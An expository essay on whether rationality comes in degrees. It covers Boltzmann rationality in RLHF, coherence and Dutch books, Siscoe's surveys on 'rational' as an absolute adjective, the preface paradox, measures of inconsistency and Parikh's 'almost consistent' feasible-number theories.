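# Does Rationality Come in Degrees? What "Approximately Rational" Means for Minds and Learning Systems

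## What "approximately rational" claims, and against which standards

Approximate rationality means coming close to a formal standard of good reasoning or good choice without quite meeting it. Economists attribute it to shoppers, neuroscientists to animals and people, and AI researchers to the programs they build and the humans who train them. The standards come from logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice, and they are mostly all-or-nothing. For example, a set of beliefs is either consistent or inconsistent, and "almost consistent" has no obvious meaning until someone defines it. There is also little agreement on what rationality is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it one of the field's most central and least well-defined concepts. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) found that AI has no unified definition of a rational agent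 either.

### How three fields use the phrase

In *Approximately Rational Consumer Demand*, Jerison and Jerison (1993) studied demand functions, which give what a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income. If a consumer always buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford, her demand function satisfies two mathematical conditions, called the Slutsky conditions. They measured how badly a demand function violates these conditions and used the size of the violation to calculate a limit on how far the function can be from better-behaved ones. Here "approximately rational" means roughly that an optimizing consumer would buy nearly the same things.

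Neuroscientists often use "approximately rational" to mean good performance on a particular task. In *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, a study of economic choice in animals, the experimenters deliberately kept the problems easy enough that "the animals approximated rational reasoning and true utility maximization". They expect logical reasoning to fail and rules of thumb to take over once the problems become too hard to compute, so the description applies only at that level of difficulty. Singletary, Gottlieb and Horga (2024), in *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability*, apply the idea to people's ability to revise their beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes.

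In AI the phrase usually points to a formula. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model of approximately rational choice, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice *c* depends on its expected utility (how good the person can expect the result to be):

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

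The number β is the "rationality parameter". At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person with a β of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time. Engineers rely on this model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of a system's outputs and a program infers from the comparisons what those people value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model, and notes that it treats every departure from a person's true values as random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are largely systematic. If someone reliably takes the worse of two options whenever the seller words it attractively, a program that assumes her errors are random will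 conclude that she likes the worse option.

Other AI researchers use almost the same words for quite different properties. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat an AI system as approximately rational if it reliably rejects any option that some alternative beats by more than a fixed margin. The definition doesn't constrain its choices between options within that margin. A Boltzmann chooser, by contrast, slightly favours the better option even when the difference is tiny, and occasionally picks the worse one even when the difference is large. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) calls an agent "almost rational" if its computing power grows without limit from one stage to the next. That definition doesn't measure how far the agent is from any standard at a particular stage, so an agent with hardly any computing power for its first million stages can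 still qualify.

### The standards

The simplest standard is logical consistency. A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

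Philosophers represent the strength of a belief by a credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms: none is negative, certain truths get 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds equals the sum of their separate credences. So coherent credences in "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" must add up to 1.

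The classic argument for coherence uses bets. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) explains, a person's credence in a claim fixes the price she should consider fair for a bet on it. If her credence in rain is 0.51, then 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose her credence in no rain is also 0.51. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker sells her that ticket and one that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses two cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets like this, each fair by her own credences but together a sure loss, is called a Dutch book. If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would take the other side of the bets. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent if and only if nobody can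 make a Dutch book against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) takes this theorem as a starting point for testing AI models.

Coherence concerns how credences fit together, not how accurate they are. Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), summed or averaged over statements. Lower scores mean greater accuracy. A credence of 0.8 in rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

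Bayes' rule is the standard for changing one's mind. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the new credence in *h* should be

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose a traveller has credence 0.2 that her train is cancelled. She thinks the probability of an empty platform is 0.5 if the train is cancelled and 0.05 if it isn't. Finding the platform empty should raise her credence to 0.10/0.14, or about 0.71. If she raised it only to 0.5, she would resemble the subjects of early experiments, who, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, revised their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly.

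The standards for choice require stable preferences to be complete and transitive. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as juice, she likes tea at least as much as juice. Someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has cyclic preferences, which no ranking from best to worst can describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cautions that completeness is arguably more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, so a person who cannot rank two careers may be breaking a rule she has no reason to follow. It also notes that transitivity applies to preferences held at one time, so someone can prefer tea on Monday and coffee on Friday without violating it.

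Expected utility theory extends the idea to gambles. A rational chooser weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5 on average, while a two-thirds chance of losing €10 and a one-third chance of winning €20 is worth €0, so a person who only wants money should take the first gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions, chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One of these, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when the same third prospect is mixed into both with the same probability. Several rival theories drop independence, so a person can violate expected utility theory and still satisfy one of its rivals.

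All these standards ignore limits of time and computing power. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

### Meeting a standard, coming closer, coming twice as close

Judging whether someone meets a standard requires only the standard. The theorems behind the standards are pass-or-fail in this way. Andrews lists three, for credences, purchases and investments under uncertainty. In each, choices or credences pass the test if and only if they fit some rational agent exactly.

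Economists also rank people by how rational they are, as in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), by Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman. Ranking two people is easy when one makes all of the other's mistakes and more. Otherwise, it requires choosing how to compare their mistakes. Suppose Ana's credences in one statement and its negation add up to 1.04, and her other credences are coherent. Ben has three such pairs, each adding up to 1.02. Ana is closer to coherence by the total excess over 1 (0.04 against 0.06), but Ben is closer by the largest single excess (0.02 against 0.04). The probability axioms do not settle which measure to use.

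"Twice as rational" requires still more. If Ana's only flaw is an excess of 0.04 and Carla's only flaw is an excess of 0.02, Ana is twice as far off. If we square the excesses, as statisticians often do with errors, she is four times as far off. Both rules put the two women in the same order and give zero to perfect coherence, so the factor of two depends on which rule we choose. "Twice as rational" also requires a zero at the bottom of the scale, whereas a zero at perfection is what "twice as irrational" requires.

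Boltzmann's β does have a zero, which corresponds to purely random choice, but it has no fixed unit. Doubling every utility in the model and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that nobody can estimate β without a calibration reward function, which amounts to knowing independently how much the person values some of the options. Two people with βs of 2 and 1 differ by a factor of two only if their utilities are already on a common scale.

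*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) defines a more usable measure for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. It calls an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value available at that moment, and it measures any other action by how far its value falls short of that maximum. A perfectly rational action therefore scores zero. Because the shortfall is measured in units of reward, we can say that one program loses twice as much as another on the same task. Comparisons across tasks depend on how each designer scaled the rewards.

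### What a claim of approximation has to supply

Anyone who calls a shopper, a brain or a language model approximately rational therefore needs to say what the standard is, how to measure the distance from it, and why a smaller distance is better.

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, thinks that researchers slide from "the model contains an approximation to Bayes' rule" to "the mind comes close to Bayes' rule" without measuring how close it comes. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. He suggests that "approximation" normally fits when someone deliberately settles for a solution that is easier to compute, or when the method comes very close to the right answer under conditions one can specify. A physicist who simulates planetary orbits because she cannot solve the equations usually does both. Many models of the mind use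 the same methods, but they don't assume that anyone is deliberately approximating, and they may assume far too few simulation runs to guarantee a close answer.

Even with a fixed standard, an error can have several possible sources. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) use a single number to measure how far a person's choices depart from expected utility. They can interpret this number as a distortion in her beliefs, in her utilities or in the prices she perceives.

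Bellot and colleagues give an example that specifies both the standard and the distance from it. They imagine a medical AI choosing between two treatments, and an observer who wants to predict its choice in a new situation. The standard is that the AI's probabilities match the real ones. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and allow a distance of up to 0.1. On a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1, an observer who assumes a perfect match can deduce that the AI rates the second treatment at most 0.4 below the first. An observer who allows for a distance of 0.1 can deduce only that the gap is at most 0.55. A smaller distance makes the AI easier to predict, which benefits the observer but not necessarily the patients.

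People most often leave the third question open. A phone number with one wrong digit is closer to the right number than one with five wrong digits, but it is just as useless. The Dutch book argument shows that incoherence exposes a person to a sure loss, but by itself it does not show that less incoherence is better than more. Someone whose credences in a claim and its negation are both 0.6 loses 20 cents on a pair of $1 tickets, one on each. If both credences are 0.51, the loss is only two cents, but a bookmaker can raise it to $20 by selling that person a thousand pairs. The size of the loss reflects the degree of incoherence only if the stakes are limited, and formal measures of incoherence have to include such a limit. Levy makes the related point that methods that only approximate Bayes' rule do not, in general, satisfy the assumptions of the usual arguments for it.

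Jerison and Jerison give at least part of an answer for consumers. If prices and income change gradually and return to where they began, a consumer who violates one of the Slutsky conditions can grow richer in real terms at every step, which is impossible for an optimizing consumer. The smaller the violation, the lower the limit on how fast this gain can accumulate.

### Internal fit and good reasons

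Nearly everything so far has concerned how a person's attitudes fit together, which philosophers call structural rationality. They distinguish it from substantive rationality, which Way (2022), in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, explains as responding correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what one's evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think the first belief is mistaken and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but someone with no views on tax can still see that the two beliefs conflict.

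Philosophers dispute whether these are two kinds of rationality or one. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) defend a deep distinction. Some philosophers reserve the word "rationality" for internal fit alone, though epistemologists mostly reject that view for beliefs. Others try to derive internal fit from good reasons. On their account, attitudes clash when at least one of them is bound to lack support, whatever the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample in which the evidence about a claim permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61, and therefore a credence of either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. A person with 0.61 in the claim and 0.40 in its negation holds two credences that her evidence allows, yet they add up to 1.01. Defenders of the derivation can reply that evidence never permits more than one credence in a claim. If it does, a person can respond acceptably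 to her evidence on each question taken separately and still be incoherent.

The reverse failure is more familiar. An astrologer who takes his credences from horoscopes can still make them coherent, and every measure of incoherence then gives him a distance of zero. Say he has credence 0.9 that today will bring good news and 0.1 that it won't, while a more sensible colleague has 0.30 and 0.68. Only the colleague is incoherent, because those credences sum to 0.98. If no good news arrives, the astrologer's summed Brier score is 1.62 and the colleague's is about 0.19, where a lower score is more accurate.

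The Brier score does not measure the use of evidence either, since the astrologer would score better on a lucky day. Luck should even out over many days, so a long record of accurate forecasts is decent evidence that someone is using evidence well, but a single score is not. The value loss that Qian and colleagues measure has the same limitation, because it deliberately compares an action with what is really best, regardless of what the agent had grounds to believe. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher John Broome, Lois eats fish that contains salmonella. Measured by lost value, she has done badly, although she had no way of knowing about the salmonella and made no mistake in her reasoning.

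## Two overconfident students: how the word "rational" behaves

Tyler and John have just taken a calculus test. Each got a C on every earlier test, and they studied equally hard for this one. Tyler is very confident that he got an A+, and John is very confident that he got an A. In a small survey asking which of them has a rational degree of confidence, most people would not pick either, although John's expectation is a little closer to what his record supports. Siscoe, who ran the survey, takes such answers in *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism* (2021) as evidence that a belief is rational only if it is perfectly rational. If he is right, an "approximately rational" belief is not rational, just as an "almost closed" door is still open.

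### Unger, Lewis and Sorensen on absolute words

Sorensen (1991) defended the thesis before the survey, arguing in *Rationality as an Absolute Concept* that "rational" is an absolute concept like "flat" and "clean", and that such concepts are best defined by what must be absent. A flat surface has no bumps or curves, and a clean one has no dirt. On this view, rationality is the absence of irrationalities such as bias, circularity, dogmatism and inconsistency, so one small bias is enough to stop a set of beliefs from being rational.

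Sorensen credits Peter Unger with first showing how much philosophers could do with absolute concepts. Unger used them in the 1970s to defend scepticism, and Stoutenburg reconstructs his argument in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*. If a surface is really flat, nothing could be flatter. In the same way, a person is really certain of something only if nobody could be more confident of anything. Knowledge requires certainty, so people know hardly anything.

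Unger had to explain how one surface can be flatter than another if neither is flat. He noticed that "very flat" means much the same as "very nearly flat", while "very bumpy" doesn't mean "very nearly bumpy". On his account, when we call the desk flatter than the pavement, we mean either that the desk is flat and the pavement isn't, or that the desk is closer to being flat. Flatness has no degrees, but closeness to flatness does. If "rational" works the same way, "John is more rational than Tyler" would mean that John is closer to being rational, without implying that he is rational.

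Awkwardly, this means that hardly anything is flat and hardly anyone is rational. David Lewis answered Unger in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He agreed that "flat" is absolute, because it sounds inconsistent to call one thing flat and another flatter. But he thought that each conversation has its own standards of precision, which shift to fit what people say. Suppose someone calls the pavement flat, and Unger replies that a desk is flatter. His reply is acceptable only if the pavement's small bumps count, so the standards rise, and by the new standards the pavement isn't flat. Lewis objected that Unger is "changing the score on you". The original claim was true enough by the standards of the time, and the stricter standards are no more legitimate. Lewis also observed that standards rise more easily than they fall, which helps explain why the sceptic seems to get the last word.

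Stoutenburg agrees with Unger. Unger's paraphrase implies that if two surfaces differ in shape at all, at most one of them is flat, whatever we are using them for. Stoutenburg argues that everyday usage doesn't refute this, because people often say things they know to be false, as when a teacher calls a sloppy drawing a square. However, according to *Philosophical Relativity by Peter Unger*, a summary of his later book, Unger came to think that "flat" has both a strict and a context-dependent reading and that neither is better.

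The dispute matters less for "rational" than one might expect, because both accounts put strict rationality at the top of the scale. They differ over how to describe our tolerance for anything lower. If someone's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.01, Lewis would say we can truly enough call her rational until somebody mentions the extra 0.01, while Unger would say she was never rational and we were speaking loosely.

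### Siscoe's tests

Linguists divide the adjectives that allow comparison into relative ones, such as "tall" and "long", and absolute ones, such as "closed" and "straight". The threshold for a relative adjective depends on context, so a child who is tall for primary school may not be tall for a basketball player. The threshold for an absolute adjective is an end of its scale. Siscoe uses three main tests to tell which kind "rational" is.

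One test is to ask somebody to "point to the tall one". This is easy with two people of ordinary height, one a little taller than the other. With two doors that are both ajar, "point to the closed one" makes no sense, even if one gap is much smaller. The pattern reverses near the top of the scale. If two basketball players are both well over seven feet, nobody knows which is "the tall one", but a shut door next to a slightly open one is obviously "the closed one". "Rational" behaves like "closed". Asking somebody to point to "the rational one" fails for Tyler and John as described, but it would succeed if John expected the C that his record supports while Tyler was too confident of a B.

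The next test is to add "completely" to the adjective. A door can be completely closed, but nobody is completely tall, since there is no greatest possible height. "Completely" can also just mean "very", as when a man is completely jealous of a friend's holiday and his wife is even more jealous. So Siscoe also checks whether something described this way could have more of the same quality. In *Belief, Rational and Justified* (2021), he points out that it sounds contradictory to call Mary completely rational in her belief and then add that she could have formed a more rational one. This is decent evidence that rationality has a maximum, but it doesn't show that plain "rational" means maximally rational. A door can be completely open too, but it still counts as open when it is open only an inch.

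That makes the remaining test more important. It looks at how people make a loose use of a word stricter in conversation. At home, a door with an inch-wide gap may count as closed. On an aeroplane about to take off, a crew member can say that the door needs to be closed but is still open an inch, and everyone accepts the stricter use. "Tall" can't be made stricter in this way. A forester looking for a redwood taller than the 380-foot record still can't reject a 375-foot tree by saying she wants tall ones.

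Siscoe's example for "rational" has Tyler needing a B on the final test to pass the course. He has stopped expecting an A+ and is now very confident of at least a B, without having studied any more. His tutor can tell him that they need to be rational about this and that he is still too confident. I find this example weak, since

 the tutor could say the same if "rational" had a middling threshold that Tyler hadn't yet reached. Another of Siscoe's examples is more telling. A reporter collecting opinions on the wage gap might say that she needs someone with rational beliefs, and mean only to exclude a passer-by who is psychotic. A researcher studying implicit bias can use the same words to turn away a volunteer with a very slight bias.

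### What the respondents picked

Siscoe put the Tyler and John question to twenty native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. He first showed them pictures of two pipes, two elephants, two doors and two lines, and asked which one they would point to as the long, large, closed or straight one. Most chose the longer pipe and the larger elephant, but most said that neither door was closed and neither line was straight. Only 25% (five people) thought that "rational" could single out one of the students. Even if we treat the twenty as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 9% to 49%, so most English speakers would probably decline to choose, but the minority who disagree could be small or nearly half.

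*Belief, Rational and Justified* reports a similar survey of 21 people. In one example, Mary looks out at a cloudless sky and concludes that it is raining, and John concludes that it is raining and hailing. Most respondents said neither had rational beliefs. They also read about Bill and Jay, who want to grow 100-foot trees and know that their chances are 40% and 20% respectively. When Siscoe asked which man was justified in believing his tree would reach 100 feet, most picked Bill, even though his tree will probably fall short. Siscoe concludes that "justified" is relative, like "tall", and so can't be a synonym of "rational".

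The weather example is extreme, however. Siscoe wants pairs from the middle of the scale, and believing in rain under a clear blue sky is close to the bottom. People would probably also hesitate to pick out "the clever one" of two adults who had both failed to add two and two, even though "clever" has no maximum degree.

The result was different in another 21 responses, where the final question described Sherlock Holmes as a master detective who often solves cases from a few clues, and Doctor Watson as less sharp, slower and often mistaken. Most respondents were willing to point to Holmes as "the rational one". Siscoe explains the difference by distinguishing two senses of "rational". A belief or credence is rational if it accords with reason, and this sense is absolute. Calling a person rational usually means that she has the capacity to reason, and this sense may be relative. As further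 evidence, he offers the sentence "Sherlock and Watson's credence are both rational", which sounds as odd as saying that a man's complexion and his business dealings are both fair.

The two senses are plausible, but the Holmes survey is poor evidence that the capacity sense is relative. People can also pick out "the closed door" when one door is shut and the other is ajar, even though "closed" is not a relative adjective. The story makes Holmes sound nearly flawless and Watson error-prone, so a respondent who took "rational" to mean perfectly rational could still have picked Holmes. Two mediocre detectives, one slightly better than the other, would make a fairer test.

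### Rational enough

In *A Theory of Epistemic Supererogation*, Han Li uses Holmes and Watson to argue that a belief can be rational without being the most rational one available. Moral philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is permissible but not required, and better than some other permissible act. The stock example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Li thinks some beliefs are supererogatory too. In Conan Doyle's "The Red-Headed League", a pawnbroker is paid well to copy out an encyclopedia. Holmes works out that the pawnbroker's assistant wanted his employer out of the house so that he could tunnel into a nearby bank. Watson has seen and heard the same things but is baffled. Li finds it far too harsh to call Watson irrational, or the physicists who had much of the evidence for general relativity before Einstein thought of the theory.

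Li explains this by distinguishing two virtues of good reasoning. Thinking of a surprising hypothesis takes creativity, which rationality doesn't require. Judging how well a hypothesis fits the evidence is more like housekeeping, which rationality can require. So Watson isn't irrational for failing to think of Holmes's solution, but he is if he still can't see that it fits the evidence after Holmes explains it. In *How Supererogation Can Save Intrapersonal Permissivism*, Li uses this distinction to defend the view that one person can rationally hold either of two incompatible beliefs on the same evidence, even if one may be better.

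Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, had made a related case about choice. A man selling his house receives a firm offer he considers good enough. The buyer is in no hurry, and the agent advises waiting a few days in case a better offer comes in, but the seller accepts at once. Slote also imagines an office worker who turns down a free snack she would enjoy because she is fine as she is, and a fairy-tale hero who wishes only for enough money to live comfortably. Slote sees nothing irrational in any of these choices. Philip Pettit objected that such people have a reason to choose the good option but no reason to choose it over the better one. Slote replied that "this is much more than I need" can be a reason.

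That reply changes what the examples show. If the seller has a good reason to stop at enough, accepting the offer may be the most rational thing he can do, and he gives up only some expected money. Slote accepts something close to this when he says that a moderate person can regard his choice as the best thing to do, though not the one that benefits him most. An absolute reading of "rational" is compatible with that view, but it conflicts with the stronger claim, which Slote defended in later work, that an act can be rational when a more rational one is available. *The Rationally Supererogatory* also argues that some actions go beyond what rationality requires.

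Siscoe replies to Li that a soldier who flees the grenade does nothing immoral, whereas a belief even slightly below the top of the rationality scale is to that extent irrational, and therefore not permissible. Siscoe doesn't have to condemn Watson, because the most rational belief for Watson may differ from the most rational belief for Holmes. Until Watson sees how the evidence supports the tunnel theory, adopting it would be irrational. Once he sees it, he has to give up his old opinion, so he never has two permissible beliefs to choose from.

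This allows Watson to be rational, but it means we need another scale to express the difference between him and Holmes. If each person's abilities help determine what is most rational for him, both can be perfectly rational even though Holmes sees far more. Li also has a reply that no survey of English speakers can rule out. He already grants that everyday talk about rationality is loose, and he doesn't rest his theory on it. If "rational" turns out to mean "maximally rational", he can say instead that Watson's belief violates no duty, and the disagreement over whether there are such duties will continue without the word "rational".

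### From the word to a scale

Even if Siscoe is right about beliefs, rationality may still have degrees in a useful sense. He accepts sentences such as "Mary's beliefs are more rational than John's", and Unger's paraphrase gives them a clear enough meaning. A strict requirement also doesn't make all failures equal. *Epistemic Supererogation* (2009), a blog post, holds that we ought to believe whatever we have most reason to believe, but that some errors are much more blameworthy than others. However, people can fall far short of the requirement without being blameworthy. Physicists before Einstein, for example, were a long way from the best theory their evidence supported, and hardly anyone would blame them for it.

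Grammar doesn't provide the measure. Some absolute words have an obvious one. Gold is purer the smaller its share of impurities, so 22-carat gold, which may contain about 8%, is less pure than gold with 1%. Flatness is harder to measure. To compare a board with one high bump to a board with many low ones, we have to choose between the largest flaw and the total, as we did with Ana's and Ben's credences, and the meaning of "flatter" doesn't settle which to use.

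"Rational" is even harder, because the items on Sorensen's list are so different from one another. One person might have a slight bias in all her political opinions, while another is scrupulously fair but believes two things that contradict each other. Neither is perfectly rational, and we can't tell who is closer from any fact about English.

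## A body of beliefs that contains a contradiction

Inconsistency has the sharpest definition of any flaw on Sorensen's list, which makes it look like the hardest one to grade. A set of statements either could all be true together or it couldn't. Classical logic, the kind that universities nearly always teach, gives a further reason to stop there, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a woman believes that the museum is open today and also that it isn't. She can reason as follows:

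1. The museum is open today.
2. So the museum is open today or pigs can fly.
3. But the museum isn't open today, so pigs can fly.

Line 2 follows from line 1 because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Line 3 rules out one of the two alternatives and keeps the other. The same steps work with any statement in place of the one about pigs, and with its negation. Logicians call this explosion. William of Soissons seems to have proved it first, in the twelfth century, and his contemporaries compared the proof to a siege engine. Most of the standard alternatives to classical logic are explosive too, according to *Paraconsistent Logic* (Priest, Tanaka and Weber 2026).

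The best argument for treating consistency as all-or-nothing is that if believing something commits a person to whatever follows from it, a single contradiction commits her to every statement, and a thousand more contradictions add nothing. An encyclopedia that gives two different dates for one battle then has the same logical consequences as a page of contradictions. In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) criticize the usual measures of information for a similar defect, since these give every inconsistent set a score of zero however much information it contains.

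### An author who expects mistakes

An author has checked each of the 99 claims in her history book and believes every one. She also knows that all earlier books in her field contained errors, so she writes in the preface that at least one of the 99 claims is false. The 99 claims and the statement in the preface can't all be true.

It's hard to see what she has done wrong, though. Suppose her credence in each claim is 0.97 and mistakes in different claims are independent. The probability that all 99 are right is then 0.97 to the power of 99, or about 0.05, so she should be about 95% confident that the book contains an error. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Makinson introduced it in 1965, and in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) he counts the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among its lessons.

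If he is right, the author must differ in some way from the woman who thinks the museum is both open and not open, even though every claim follows logically from each person's beliefs.

### Counting the conflicts

Computer scientists have proposed many ways to measure inconsistency, partly because databases often contain conflicting entries. The most obvious is to count the minimum number of statements that must be deleted to make the rest consistent. *Computing Inconsistency Measures Under Differential Privacy* (2025) lists this "optimal repair" measure alongside a "drastic" one that shows only whether there is any inconsistency.

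Other measures use minimal inconsistent subsets, which are groups of statements that can't all be true but become consistent if any one of them is dropped. *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2008) counts these groups. Another option is to count the statements that belong to at least one group.

Kevin Knight's measure uses probabilities instead. A set's level, *h*, is the largest number for which some assignment of probabilities that obeys the axioms gives every statement in the set a probability of at least *h*. A consistent set gets 1, because we can give probability 1 to a situation in which every statement is true. The pair "p" and "not p" gets 1/2, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. A self-contradictory statement always has probability 0, so any set that contains one gets 0.

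A book with *n* claims and a preface like our author's contains *n* + 1 statements. At least one of them is false in every possible situation, so on average at most *n* are true. The average number of true statements is also the sum of their probabilities. If every statement has a probability of at least *h*, it follows that

$$(n+1)\,h \le n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \le \frac{n}{n+1}$$

An example with *n* + 1 equally likely situations shows that *h* can reach this limit. In each of the first *n*, a different claim is false and everything else is true, including the preface. In the last, all the claims are true and the preface is false. Each statement is false in exactly one situation, so each has probability *n*/(*n* + 1). This assumes that any one claim could be false while the others are true. A book with 99 claims gets 0.99, and a book with two gets 2/3. A book with one claim gets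 1/2, as it should, because its claim and preface are just "p" and "not p".

The measures give quite different results for a few simple cases:

| Beliefs | Fewest to delete | Minimal inconsistent subsets | Statements in some conflict | Knight's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p" and "not p" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99 claims and the preface | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Ten unrelated pairs like "p" and "not p" | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
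| "The museum was shut all day", and ten beliefs that some particular friend went round it that day | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.5 |
| The single statement "p and not p" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the first two counts, the author is no better or worse than someone who believes "p" and "not p". Of the five, she is the worst on the number of statements in conflict but the closest to consistency on Knight's level.

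Most researchers in this field think that a conflict is milder if it takes more statements to produce it. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) gives a condition called Almost Consistency, which requires the measure of a minimal conflict to shrink towards zero as the number of statements in it grows. Hunter and Konieczny motivate the idea with a lottery. Someone believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one ticket will win. With three tickets these beliefs clash badly, but with a million there is intuitively almost no conflict.

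Counting minimal conflicts doesn't capture this, since the count is 1 for a lottery of any size. So in their 2008 paper Hunter and Konieczny divide the blame for each conflict equally among the beliefs involved. Each of the author's 100 statements gets 0.01. In the museum example, the belief that the museum was shut gets 5 (half the blame for each of ten conflicts), and each belief about a friend gets 0.5. These scores are a sensible guide to which belief to reconsider first.

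Knight's level works well for the lottery, but when a set contains several unrelated conflicts, it depends only on the worst one. Ten unrelated contradictions get the same 0.5 as one, so the level stays the same even after someone resolves nine of them.

It also depends on how the beliefs are divided into statements. If the author joined her 99 claims with "and" to make one sentence, her level would drop from 0.99 to 0.5, because that sentence and the preface contradict each other. Hunter and Konieczny defend this kind of sensitivity for some purposes. For example, a customer who asks for two features in a new computer system has made two requirements, and it matters which one causes trouble. But beliefs aren't clearly separated the way written sentences are, so it isn't clear whether the author has 99 beliefs about her subject or a single belief that combines them.

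Some measures avoid this problem by taking into account what is inside the sentences. One, described in Hunter and Konieczny's 2010 paper, is the share of the basic facts that we would have to treat as both true and false in order to accept everything in the set. For the author this share is one in 99, however she divides her claims into sentences. For "p" and "not p" it is one in one. But a person can improve this score by adding unrelated beliefs. If someone keeps believing "p" and "not p" but picks up 98 unrelated beliefs about birds, her share also falls to one in 99.

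### How far away the explosion is

Even a set with a level of 0.99 entails everything, so the argument from explosion still needs an answer. Part of the answer is that the author needs all 100 of her statements to derive a contradiction, while someone who believes "p" and "not p" needs only two. In the 100 equally likely situations above, any three of her statements are all true in 97, so a conclusion that follows from those three has a probability of at least 0.97. That minimum falls to 0.5 with fifty premises and reaches zero only when an argument uses all 100.

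Makinson similarly treats the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" as a "lossy" rule when the premises are uncertain. However, Knight's measure requires only that suitable probabilities exist, whether or not the evidence supports them, so a book of 99 wild guesses with the same preface would also score 0.99.

A contradiction can also be distant because its proof is long. In *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, Parikh (1971) added to ordinary arithmetic the idea of a "feasible" number, roughly one that somebody could actually count to. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, gives a simple version with three main axioms:

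- 0 is feasible.
- If a number is feasible, so is the next one.
- A certain enormous number is not feasible.

These axioms are inconsistent, because anyone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 will eventually reach the enormous number. But if that number is big enough, nobody could ever write out the proof of the contradiction. Parikh called such theories "almost consistent".

He had to exclude mathematical induction on feasibility, because it would prove in a few lines that every number is feasible. *On Feasible Numbers* (Sazonov, 1995) describes a version in which products of feasible numbers are also feasible, so ten squarings take you from 2 to 2 to the power of 1,024. The number that isn't feasible therefore has to be extremely large. It is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels. Any proof of a contradiction then needs at least roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰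 symbols, which is more than the number of electrons in the universe. Sazonov objects that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ already seems infeasible, yet replacing the tower with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would make a proof of a contradiction short enough to write out.

Parikh also proved that if a sufficiently short proof in such a theory leads to a statement of ordinary arithmetic, then ordinary arithmetic can prove that statement without the new axioms. In principle the theory entails that 2 + 2 = 5, but any proof of this would be too long for a person to write. This answers the claim that one contradiction is as bad as a thousand.

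Proof length and Knight's level rank these cases in opposite orders. If we take ordinary arithmetic for granted, Parikh's three axioms form a minimal conflict, so Knight's method gives them 2/3, the same as a book with two claims. The author gets a higher level, 0.99, but she can write out her contradiction in about a hundred steps, fewer than Parikh's axioms require.

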